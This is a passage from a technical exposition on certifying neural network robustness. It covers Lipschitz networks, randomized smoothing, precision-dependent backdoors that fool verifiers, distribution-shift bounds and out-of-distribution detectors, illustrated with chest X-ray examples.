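With several logits, the prediction depends on the margin, the gap between the highest logit and the runner-up. Suppose F computes the logits and the input moves a distance r. The vector of logits then moves at most Lr. The shortest way to close the margin is to lower the highest logit and raise the runner-up by the same amount a. This closes the margin by 2a and moves the logit vector a distance of √(a² + a²) = a√2. Each unit of movement therefore closes the margin by at most √2, and the prediction can't change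 while √2 × Lr is smaller than the margin. This gives

certified radius = margin / (L√2).

A margin of 0.34 with L = 1 gives a radius of 0.24.

A large margin does not guarantee robustness if L is also large. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one small photograph. An ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2, but changing the photograph by about 0.07 in the right direction reduces that margin to zero. A network with L = 1 has a much smaller margin but a certified radius of 0.24.

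### Why multiplying layer constants gives a loose bound

An upper bound on L is enough for a valid certificate, since overestimating L only makes the radius smaller. The simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. ReLU's constant is 1, and a linear layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

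The product is often far too large because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks. Suppose the first layer multiplies x₁ by 10 and x₂ by 0.1, and the second multiplies x₁ by 0.1 and x₂ by 10. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the two layers' constants is 100. The certified radius would be a hundredth of what the true constant would give. The error compounds with depth. Overstating each of 30 layers' constants by a factor of 1.5 overstates the network's constant by a factor of about 190,000.

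Orthogonal weight matrices avoid this problem. An orthogonal matrix W satisfies WᵀW = I, so it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. The next layer therefore has no stretching to reverse.

The small network from the previous section shows that this method can give the exact radius. Its first layer computes x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂. The matrix for this layer is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, so its Lipschitz constant is √2. The last layer has the weight vector (−1, 1), whose length is √2, so its constant is also √2. The product of the two constants is 2. At the input (1, 0.5) the score is 1, so the certified l2 radius is 1 / 2 = 0.5, which is the distance to the nearest change of class.

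Ordinary training steps would soon make the weights non-orthogonal. Brau and colleagues describe three remedies:

- A penalty on the difference between WᵀW and I pulls the weights back towards orthogonality, but they end up only close to it.
- A formula that always outputs an orthogonal matrix can compute the weights from unconstrained parameters. This is exact, but the network has to evaluate the formula throughout training.
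- The training algorithm can move from one orthogonal matrix directly to another.

Certificates take little computation when the weights are orthogonal, but the margins may still be tiny, so training has to enlarge them too. GloRo, which Leino and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this by adding an extra class during training. Its logit equals the runner-up's logit plus √2·Lε, where ε is the desired radius. The extra class has the highest logit whenever the margin is too small to certify ε, and the loss then penalises the network even if it ranks the correct class first among the real ones.

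### LipNeXt and the scaling of Lipschitz networks

For years, Lipschitz networks were small, most with 32 million parameters or fewer, and did poorly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained Lipschitz networks with one and two billion parameters.

The training algorithm multiplies each orthogonal matrix by another orthogonal matrix close to the identity, so the product stays orthogonal. Computing the second matrix exactly is slow, so the algorithm approximates it with the first few terms of a power series. The approximation errors accumulate, so once per pass through the training data the algorithm replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

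An image network also has to combine information from neighbouring positions, and most do so by convolution, which computes weighted sums over small patches. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around at the borders, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts one sixteenth of its channels by one position in each of four directions and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. In place of ReLU, the network takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

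Hu and colleagues trained separate models for l2 radii of 36/255 (0.14) and 1. The table compares these models with two earlier Lipschitz networks on ImageNet. One version of BRONet was also trained on synthetic images from a generative model.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, model for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Accuracy, model for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
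| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet with synthetic images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues claim that LipNeXt gains 8 points at radius 1 and 3 points at radius 36/255. The 8-point gain is over LiResNet, which has a fortieth as many parameters. The 3-point gain is over BRONet trained without synthetic images, but LipNeXt leads BRONet trained with them by only 0.5 points. LipNeXt used no synthetic images here, so it might gain from them too.

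The stronger evidence for the design is that larger versions kept improving. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, widening the network from 64 million to 256 million and then one billion parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 26.2% and then 30.0%. Adding depth helped less, and going from 64 to 128 layers gave no improvement.

These radii are small for an image. A change with an l2 norm of 1, spread evenly over the 50,176 pixels of a chest X-ray, alters each pixel by 0.0045, which is just over one step on a scale of 256 grey levels.

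### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no special architecture. It turns any base classifier into a smoothed classifier, whose prediction is the class that the base classifier most often assigns to noisy copies of the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify a prediction as follows:

1. Choose a noise level σ and train the base classifier on images with Gaussian noise of this standard deviation in every pixel. A classifier that has seen only clean images may fail on noisy ones.
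2. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common class as the candidate.
3. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
4. Compute a lower bound p_A on the candidate's true vote share that holds with 99.9% confidence. No other class can have a share above p_B = 1 − p_A.
5. If p_A is above one half, return the candidate and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

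The radius is

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof uses the worst possible base classifier. Changing the image by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all base classifiers that give the candidate a share of 0.9 before the move, the one that costs the candidate the most votes has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. After a move of length r, the candidate's share under this classifier is Φ(1.28 − r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This share reaches one half at r = 1.28σ = 0.64, so the candidate keeps its majority after any shorter move, whichever of these base classifiers is used. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote shares alone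 can't justify a larger radius.

Sampling reduces the radius slightly. If the candidate gets exactly 90% of 1,000 votes, p_A is about 0.866 and the radius is 0.55. At the same 90% share, 100,000 votes give a radius of 0.63. The largest radius that can be certified with that many votes is about 3.8σ, or 1.9 at this noise level, because even a unanimous vote can't prove that the share is 1.

Cohen and colleagues obtained a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. They estimated these figures from 500 test images, so each could be off by a few points. More noise gives larger radii but hides more of the image, and ordinary accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

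The formula holds for any base classifier, however it was trained, so a better one can raise certified accuracy while the certificates remain valid. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) trained the base classifier on noisy copies of inputs that had been altered to fool the smoothed classifier. Certified accuracy rose to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2. Hu and colleagues note that later work improved the results further by using diffusion models, a type of image generator, to remove the noise before classification.

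### Smoothing as a Lipschitz bound

The smoothing radius is itself a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. If p(x) is the share of noisy copies of x that the base classifier assigns to a given class, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is a Lipschitz function of x with constant 1/σ. This holds for any base classifier because averaging over the noise smooths out its jumps. Salman and colleagues used this property to give a shorter proof of Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

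In the example, σ = 0.5, so each class's transformed share can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. The gap between two classes can therefore change by at most 4 per unit. The gap is 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56, so the certified radius is 2.56 / 4 = 0.64, as before.

| | Lipschitz network | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Special layers and training | Any classifier that copes with noise |
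| Work per certificate | One pass | About 100,000 passes |
| Guarantee | Certain, if the bound on L is correct | Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong |
| Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 | 22.4% (LipNeXt, 2026) | 37% (Cohen and colleagues, 2019) |

In 2019, smoothing certified a larger share of images at radius 1 than the largest Lipschitz network did in 2026, but it takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on a graphics card of the time. Predicting without a certificate requires far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can also force it to abstain by pushing the vote close to a tie.

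Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% error rate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that a lower rate would need many more noisy copies. The second point seems overstated. When the top class receives 90% of 100,000 votes, lowering the permitted error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million shrinks the radius only from 0.632 to 0.628. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy depended little on the permitted error rate. The computation needed for the first 100,000 passes is a stronger objection, especially for a hospital that wants a certificate with every diagnosis.

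### Smoothing and l-infinity changes

For an image with d pixels, an l2 certificate of radius R also guarantees an l-infinity radius of only R/√d. For the chest X-ray, the l2 radius of 0.64 gives an l-infinity radius of 0.64 / 224 = 0.0029, less than one grey level.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other distances. In 2020, several groups proved that no kind of noise removes this difficulty for l-infinity changes if the certificate relies only on vote shares.

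The noise has to grow with the number of pixels because averaging reduces it. Suppose every pixel gets independent noise with standard deviation σ, and an attacker brightens every pixel by ε. The noise can hide the change in a single pixel, but the noise in the average brightness of all d pixels has a standard deviation of only σ/√d. A base classifier that used average brightness could therefore distinguish the altered images from the originals and switch its votes. A certificate based on vote shares alone has to hold for this base classifier too, so σ has to grow roughly in proportion to ε√d.

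Certifying an l-infinity radius of 8/255 on the chest X-ray with a vote share of 0.9 would require Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 5.5. That is more than five times the range from black to white, so the noise would hide the image.

Higher resolution does not necessarily shrink the l-infinity radius, however. Enlarging a 56 × 56 image to 224 × 224 turns each pixel into a block of 16, and averaging over a block cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can therefore tolerate more noise. Four times the noise makes the l2 radius four times as large, and the higher resolution makes √d four times as large, so the l-infinity radius stays the same. A diagnosis that depends on fine detail would benefit less because averaging removes the detail too.

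### Transformers and text

Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no global Lipschitz constant. It operates on tokens, which are pieces of the input such as words or image patches, and replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over all tokens. The weights depend on products of token vectors, so a small change in one vector can have a large effect if other vectors are large.

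For example, let three tokens be the numbers x, t and −t, and let all the layer's weight matrices equal 1. At x = 0, the layer's output for the first token is 0, and it changes with x at a rate of (1 + 2t²) / 3. This rate is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, and it grows without bound as t increases, so no single L covers every value of t.

If the tokens are bounded, a finite L exists, but it may be too large to be useful. Researchers have also replaced the products with squared distances, which gives a Lipschitz constant that grows with the length of the input. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a transformer this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt borrows parts of its overall design from transformers but uses shifts instead of attention. Randomized smoothing doesn't have this problem, since its base classifier can be a transformer.

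For text, l2 distance is a poor measure of the changes an attacker can make. A common alternative is Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Brau and colleagues describe a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2025) that bounds each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to an extension of this distance. One pass through the network then certifies that the prediction will stay the same under up to a certain number of edits, such as two.

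Such a certificate covers typing errors and deliberate misspellings within the limit, but not a paraphrase that takes more edits, even if the meaning is identical. It can also cover edits that should change the answer. In a radiology report, for example, deleting one word turns "no pneumonia" into "pneumonia". If a model reads reports word by word, a certificate of one edit for this report would prove that the model gives the same answer to both versions, and so gets one of them wrong.

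### When the running program breaks the proof

Certificates rely on theorems about real numbers, but computers round the results of arithmetic. A 32-bit floating-point number can't represent 2²⁴ + 1, so a program that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gets 0. With 64-bit numbers, it gets 1. The result also depends on the order of operations, which can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed at once.

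Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited these differences. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added neurons that compute sums like the one above. The altered network gives wrong answers when the result indicates a particular precision or order of operations. One such network was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run on a graphics card with the Flux library, was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed them one at a time.

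Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the altered networks. All ten configurations missed the backdoor that depended on precision and the hardest of three that depended on the order of operations. Six, including all three configurations of β-CROWN, also missed the backdoor in the Flux example. β-CROWN is part of the verifier that won the 2025 and 2026 competitions.

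The verifiers' results were correct for the network as a mathematical function, or for one way of computing it, but the running program computed a different function. All these networks were designed to produce misleading proofs, and the hardest order-dependent backdoor never became active in any environment that Szász and colleagues tried. In an ordinary network, rounding usually shifts the scores very slightly and matters only close to a decision boundary. The danger is greatest when a hospital gets its network from a supplier it can't trust. A proof by interval bounds holds for the deployed program if the program always uses the same order of operations and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding. Changing the graphics card or batch size could invalidate such a proof.

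A certifier can also contain programming errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the published code for GloRo. They trained an ordinary digit classifier with no special robustness, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer. These changes cancel out, so the network's behaviour and its true Lipschitz constant stayed essentially the same. But the code mishandled very small weights and computed a constant that was far too low. It reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and certified at an l2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within this radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

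A second error made the code certify, at any radius, any prediction whose logits were all equal. The margin is then zero, so the certified radius should also be zero. An attacker who knows the network's weights can search for an input that produces such logits.

A deeper flaw in GloRo is that it estimates spectral norms by power iteration, which approaches the true norm from below. Power iteration repeatedly applies a matrix to a vector, which gradually turns towards the direction that the matrix stretches most. For a matrix that multiplies x₁ by 3 and x₂ by 1, starting from (1, 1), the first three estimates are 2.24, 2.98 and 2.9998, while the true norm is 3. Stopping early therefore underestimates L and overstates the radius, by 34% if only the first estimate is used. A certifier needs a method that approaches the norm from above.

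Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. Their certifier computes upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants once, using exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers, and reuses them for every prediction. The machine-checked proof rules out the errors they found in GloRo's code. The proof assumes that the network computes its logits in exact arithmetic, but a deployed network normally uses floating point.

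## Guarantees when the whole population of inputs shifts

The certificates described so far apply to one image and its close neighbours. Hospital B's X-rays come from different patients, so they are not slightly altered copies of hospital A's. Hospital B needs to know how often the model will be wrong across its patients. Some researchers therefore bound a model's average loss on every target distribution within a stated distance of the source distribution. The bound depends on how they measure that distance.

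### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

TV(Pₛ, Pₜ) = max over events A of |Pₛ(A) − Pₜ(A)|.

It equals the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, then

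average loss on Pₜ ≤ average loss on Pₛ + TV(Pₛ, Pₜ),

because at worst all the probability that moves goes from cases with loss 0 to cases with loss 1.

Suppose the hospitals differ only in prevalence, with pneumonia in 1.2% of hospital A's images and 34.2% of hospital B's. The total variation distance is 0.33, so a model with a 10% error rate at A has at most a 43% error rate at B. The 33-point limit on the increase can't be lowered without knowing more about the model, because a classifier that always outputs "healthy" has an error rate of 1.2% at A and 34.2% at B.

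Suppose that hospital B's scanner prints a faint mark on every image and hospital A's never does. An image has the mark with probability 0 at A and 1 at B, so the total variation distance is 1 and the bound gives no guarantee. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) consider total variation unsuitable for such shifts because it reaches its maximum whenever two distributions don't overlap, however close together they are.

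### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance takes into account how far the images move. Imagine pairing hospital A's images with hospital B's so that the pairs use up both distributions exactly. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance within a pair under the best possible pairing:

W(Pₛ, Pₜ) = min over pairings of E[d(x, x′)].

For labelled images, the usual convention sets the distance between images with different labels to infinity.

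If the loss is L-Lipschitz in the input, the two losses in a pair differ by at most L times the distance between the images. Averaging over all pairs gives

average loss on Pₜ ≤ average loss on Pₛ + L × W(Pₛ, Pₜ).

If the scanner's mark changes four pixels by 0.1 each, every image moves an l2 distance of √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2. If the average loss at hospital A is 0.10 and L = 0.5, the average loss at hospital B is at most 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.20.

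Classification error can't serve as the loss here because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. The loss can instead be one minus the probability the model gives the correct class, which has no such jump. With two classes, every wrong prediction then has a loss of at least 0.5, so an average loss of 0.20 allows an error rate of up to 40%.

The table shows both bounds for four changes, made one at a time, with the same starting loss and L. Every image from hospital A is assumed to have some black background.

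| Change at hospital B | Total variation | Loss bound from it | Wasserstein (l2) | Loss bound from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint mark on every image | 1 | none | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Every pixel brighter by 0.1 | 1 | none | 22.4 | none |
| Pneumonia in 34.2% of images instead of 1.2% | 0.33 | 0.43 | infinite | none |
| Tuberculosis in 5% of patients | 0.05 | 0.15 | infinite | none |

Neither bound helps with the brighter scanner. The Wasserstein bound also requires a small Lipschitz constant L, and Kumar and colleagues point out that this constant becomes extremely large for an ordinary deep network.

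### Training against the worst nearby distribution

Developers can train a model to keep its worst-case loss low, instead of computing a bound once it is finished. This method, distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the highest average loss on any distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the training distribution. Nobody can solve this problem efficiently for deep networks and an arbitrary ρ.

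Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the fixed limit ρ with a price γ on movement. For each training image x, the algorithm searches for an altered image x′ that maximises

loss(x′) − γ‖x′ − x‖².

It then updates the weights using x′ in place of x, with the label of x. If γ is large enough and the loss is smooth, the penalty curves downwards faster than the loss can curve upwards. The expression then has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds reliably. This argument does not hold for ReLU networks, which have kinks, so the method uses smooth activation functions.

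Let φ be the maximum of the expression above, averaged over the training images. For any ρ, the average loss on every distribution within ρ is at most

γρ + φ + a term for sampling error,

where ρ now limits the average squared distance.

Suppose an image has a loss of 0.10 that rises by 0.5 per unit of distance in the worst direction. With γ = 1.25, the move that maximizes loss minus penalty has length 0.2. It raises the loss to 0.20 and incurs a penalty of 1.25 × 0.04 = 0.05, so φ = 0.15. If every image behaves this way, the certificate for ρ = 0.04 is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20 before sampling error, which equals the true worst case. For ρ = 0.16, the same γ gives 0.35 while the true worst case is 0.30, so the certificate is still valid but no longer tight.

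The developer chooses γ and learns the corresponding ρ only after training. The theory requires a large γ, which means a small ρ. With a small γ, the method is a heuristic without guarantees, and Sinha and colleagues report that it then does worse than other kinds of adversarial training. On handwritten digits, their network kept a test accuracy of at least 99%, but the single-peak condition held for only 98% of the training images.

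The sampling term is a bigger problem. It shrinks as the training set grows, but it depends on the size of the network. Sinha and colleagues concede that it may make the bounds too large for security-critical use, and they left it out when they plotted their certificate against the measured worst-case loss. The close match in those plots therefore supports γρ + φ as an estimate, but the full guarantee, which includes the sampling term, is weaker.

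### Certified accuracy with random transformations

Kumar and colleagues give a guarantee on accuracy over the whole population of inputs, without using the network's Lipschitz constant or a special training objective. Their model applies a random transformation, such as a change of brightness, to each input and classifies the result once. The method is related to randomized smoothing, which certifies a single prediction by taking a vote over many random copies of the input.

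The proof uses both distances. Suppose the best pairing matches image x with image x′. After the random transformation, each becomes a distribution over images, and these two distributions can overlap even if x and x′ differ. By the total variation bound, the model's chance of being right on x and on x′ differs by at most the total variation distance between them. If a concave, increasing function ψ bounds this distance in terms of d(x, x′), then averaging over all pairs gives

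accuracy on Pₜ ≥ accuracy on Pₛ − ψ(W(Pₛ, Pₜ)).

The distance d can measure the strength of a transformation instead of the change in pixels. Kumar and colleagues use a brightness change of strength θ for greyscale images whose brightest pixel is 1. It adds 2^θ − 1 times the image's mean brightness to every pixel, then rescales the image so its brightest pixel is 1 again. If hospital B's scanner adds a quarter of the mean brightness, the strength is log₂ 1.25 = 0.32. Suppose the model adds a random strength between 0 and 12. The total strength ranges from 0 to 12 for hospital A's images and from 0.32 to 12.32 for hospital B's. These ranges share all but 0.32 / 12 = 2.7% of their length, so accuracy falls by at most 2.7 points, whereas measuring a similar brightening in pixels gave no guarantee.

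The drawback is that the classifier has to work on the transformed images. At strength 12, an image with a mean brightness of 0.4 keeps only about 1/1,600 of its contrast.

For some transformations, randomisation removes the effect of the shift completely. Hue is an angle on a colour wheel, so after rotation by a random angle, an image and its hue-shifted copy have the same distribution. The bound then subtracts nothing, however large the hue shift. On CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues certified an accuracy of 87.9% under any hue shift. For changes in the balance of red, green and blue, they kept one randomly chosen colour channel, rescaled it and discarded the other two, which gave a certified accuracy of 87.1%. Without any randomness, a hospital could similarly cancel the effect of a scanner that multiplies all pixels by a constant by dividing every X-ray by its highest pixel value.

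Computing a certificate for the whole population took about 25 seconds, less than Cohen and colleagues needed to certify one ImageNet image. The theorem also covers attackers whose changes are limited only on average across images. With Gaussian pixel noise of σ = 0.5 and an average l2 change of 0.2, accuracy falls by at most 16 percentage points, even if the attacker changes one image in ten by 2 and leaves the rest alone.

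However, the distance is infinite if no transformation in the chosen family turns one image into the other. The brightness guarantee therefore does not cover a scanner that changes the brightness and also adds a faint mark. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that distances fixed in advance may not suit more complicated shifts, such as changes in the weather.

### Letting a generative model define the changes

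Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, learn the set of possible changes from data. They train a generative model on pairs of original and changed images. The generator G takes an image x and a code of eight numbers, and outputs a changed version of x. For each image, it also learns a mean code μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The set of changes to be covered is

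S(x) = {G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ}.

Wu and colleagues verify a classifier by connecting the generator's output to the classifier's input and treating the two as one network. The image stays fixed, so the verifier searches over eight numbers instead of hundreds of pixels.

The generator's last layer uses the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Splitting on the sign of a neuron's input makes ReLU linear in each branch but leaves the sigmoid curved. Wu and colleagues therefore enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines and run the verifier Marabou. If Marabou finds no counterexample, the proof is complete. If it finds one, the procedure checks it against the true sigmoids. If the counterexample is false, the lines are too loose at that point, so the procedure adds a bound with one bend that excludes it and runs Marabou again.

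Wu and colleagues tested shear, which slants handwritten digits, on the first 100 test images that the classifier got right, allowing 20 minutes for each. They certified 76 images at δ = 0.1, four at δ = 0.2 and none at δ = 0.5. For brightness, they certified 99, 96 and 89 at the same values of δ.

Because δ counts standard deviations from the mean code, the set with δ = 0.1 covers only changes very close to the typical one. Even if a single number in the code controlled all the shear, this set would cover at most about 8% of the changes that the generator's distribution produces.

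The networks were also small. The classifier had two hidden layers with 192 neurons in total and about 109,000 parameters, and the generator had about 632,000 parameters. The shear problem was still a benchmark in the 2025 verification competition. Kaulen and colleagues list the combined networks there at 342,000 to 855,000 parameters.

Wu and colleagues also compared training methods under shear. Adversarial training with PGD reached 79.5% accuracy on generated test images, and a method that looks for features that predict equally well in several environments reached 78.7%. At δ = 0.1, however, the verifier certified 73.8% of the correctly classified images for adversarial training and only 37.0% for the other method. Training on the generator's own output did best, with 96.5% accuracy and 86.6% certified, but the comparison favours this method because the same generator produced its training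 images and defined the test.

The proof's value depends on how well the generator models the shift. For example, a generator that ignored its code and returned the original image would let the verifier certify every correctly classified image at any δ.

Wu and colleagues accept the limitation and give three replies. A failed proof produces a counterexample that a person can inspect to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. A successful proof still covers a large class of inputs. Earlier theory shows that, under favourable conditions, this kind of generator can closely approximate any real example of the shift, though Wu and colleagues note that these conditions may not hold in practice.

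The first reply works for unrealistic images that the generator wrongly includes. It doesn't help with realistic images that the generator leaves out, because a successful proof produces no image to inspect. Developers could look for such gaps by holding back some real pairs and searching for the code that best reproduces each changed image. Even a close match would not be exact, so the proof would also have to cover a small pixel radius around each generated image.

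Despite the paper's title, a program produced the changed images in these experiments. For a real scanner, developers would need X-rays of the same patients from both machines.

### Who could know the size of the shift

All these guarantees require someone to supply a limit, whether ρ, a Wasserstein distance or δ. Before a move to a new scanner, engineers could image the same test object on both machines to measure how the scanner affects an image. This would not measure differences between the patients or in how radiologists label them.

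If hospital B compared unlabelled X-rays with hospital A's, even a perfect measurement of the Wasserstein distance between them would give only a lower limit on the shift, and the guarantee needs an upper limit. The distance between the images alone can never exceed the distance between labelled images, because adding labels only rules out pairings. Domain adaptation theory uses a different distance, which engineers can estimate from unlabelled images, but the theory also needs an assumption about the labels.

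If nobody knows the size of the shift, the certificate is only a conditional statement, but it can still be used to calculate how large a shift is acceptable. Suppose the model with random brightness changes is 88% accurate at hospital A, and hospital B requires 80%. The bound allows a loss of 8 points, which corresponds to a brightness shift of 0.08 × 12 = 0.96. Hospital B can check whether the new scanner stays within this limit, although the guarantee assumes that nothing else has changed.

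Labels from hospital B would make the assumption unnecessary. If radiologists labelled 400 randomly chosen images and the model got 85% of them right, they could estimate its accuracy there to within about 3.5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. A population certificate is therefore most useful before labelled images exist, or for a later change such as a new scanner.

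## Detecting unfamiliar inputs by modelling the training data

A population certificate needs a limit on the shift, and nobody can set one for a disease the developers never considered. A detector can work without that limit because it needs only examples of familiar inputs. One family of detectors learns what hospital A's X-rays look like without using the diagnoses, then flags images that don't fit.

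### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A detector gives higher scores to more unusual inputs and flags those that score above a threshold. Developers rarely have OOD images in advance, so they usually set the threshold using held-out ID images, for example so that 95% of them score below it.

**AUROC** is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input. It is the same measure as the AUC in the pneumonia study and doesn't require a fixed threshold. If three ID images score 1, 2 and 4 and two OOD images score 3 and 5, five of the six ID-OOD pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Chance gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector usually ranks ID images as more unusual than OOD images.

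**FPR@95** is the share of OOD inputs accepted as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. "FPR" stands for "false positive rate", which can be confusing because "positive" here means ID, so a false positive is an OOD input accepted as normal.

Neither measure depends on how rare OOD inputs are, and in practice they can be very rare. Suppose hospital B takes 100,000 X-rays, of which 100 are OOD, and its detector has an FPR@95 of 5%. The detector catches 95 of the 100, but it also flags 5% of the other 99,900, or 4,995 false alarms. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are correct.

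This would be an excellent detector by the usual standards, with an AUROC of 0.99 if the ID and OOD scores follow bell curves of equal width. Under the same assumption, a threshold that flags only 0.1% of ID images would cut the false alarms to about 100 but catch only 58 of the 100 OOD images.

### Boundaries, random cuts and distances

A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the training data. It scores a new input by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, where the similarity between two inputs at distance d can be, for example, exp(−d²). Training chooses the weights and a cut-off that most examples reach, and a parameter limits the share that may score below it. If the only training examples are the numbers 0 and 1, each gets a weight of one half, and the cut-off is 0.68, which is the score of both examples. The detector accepts a new input of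 0.5, which scores 0.78, and flags an input of 3, which scores 0.01.

An isolation forest counts how many random cuts it takes to separate an input from the rest. Each tree picks a feature at random, cuts the data at a random point between that feature's lowest and highest values, and repeats this on both sides until every example is alone. Suppose five images in hospital A's archive have an average brightness of 0.40, 0.42, 0.44, 0.46 and 0.80. The first cut has an 85% chance of falling between 0.46 and 0.80, which would isolate the brightest image immediately. The image at 0.44 always needs at least two cuts. The forest averages each image's count over many trees and treats a low average as a sign that the image is unusual.

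This works well for cleaning an archive that already contains anomalies, but less well on new inputs. If all the training images lie between 0.40 and 0.46, no cut can fall outside that range, so a new image at 0.80 falls on the same side of every cut as the one at 0.46 and gets the same score.

Nearest-neighbour detectors score an input by its distance to the closest training example, or to the k-th closest, which is less sensitive to a single odd example. Distances between raw pixels can be misleading, so developers usually compare representations from a network pretrained on other images. PatchCore, which *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) extends, stores the representations of small patches from normal images. It scores a new image by the patch that is farthest from its closest stored match, so one small scratch is enough to raise the score, and the patch's position shows where the scratch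 is.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short vector and then tries to rebuild the image from that vector. Developers train it only on normal images and use the distance between an image and its reconstruction as the anomaly score.

For example, suppose images have two pixels, and both have the same value in normal images. An autoencoder can then compress an image to the average of its pixels. It reproduces (0.6, 0.6) exactly but turns (0.8, 0.2) into (0.5, 0.5), an error of 0.42.

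The method assumes that the network will fail to reconstruct unfamiliar images, but its training doesn't ensure this. The same autoencoder reproduces the all-black image (0, 0) perfectly, even if no training image was black. Larger models have the same weakness. Li and colleagues added noise to photographs of textures and had a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet remove it. The model often restored the textures accurately.

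### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model can also estimate the probability density p(x) of the training distribution at an image x. The score is then −log p(x), so images with low density count as unusual.

A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a vector z of the same length. Training adjusts f until the vectors of the training images follow a standard Gaussian distribution as closely as possible. The density of an image follows from

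log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

where p_z is the Gaussian density and the last term measures how much f stretches the space around x. For a single pixel with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, f(x) = 10(x − 0.5). The stretch is 10 everywhere, so the density is 10 × 0.399 = 3.99 at x = 0.5 and 10 × 0.0044 = 0.044 at x = 0.8, where z = 3.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. A suitably weighted sum of its errors over many noise levels gives a lower bound on log p(x), so the denoising loss can serve as the anomaly score.

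### Inspecting manufactured parts

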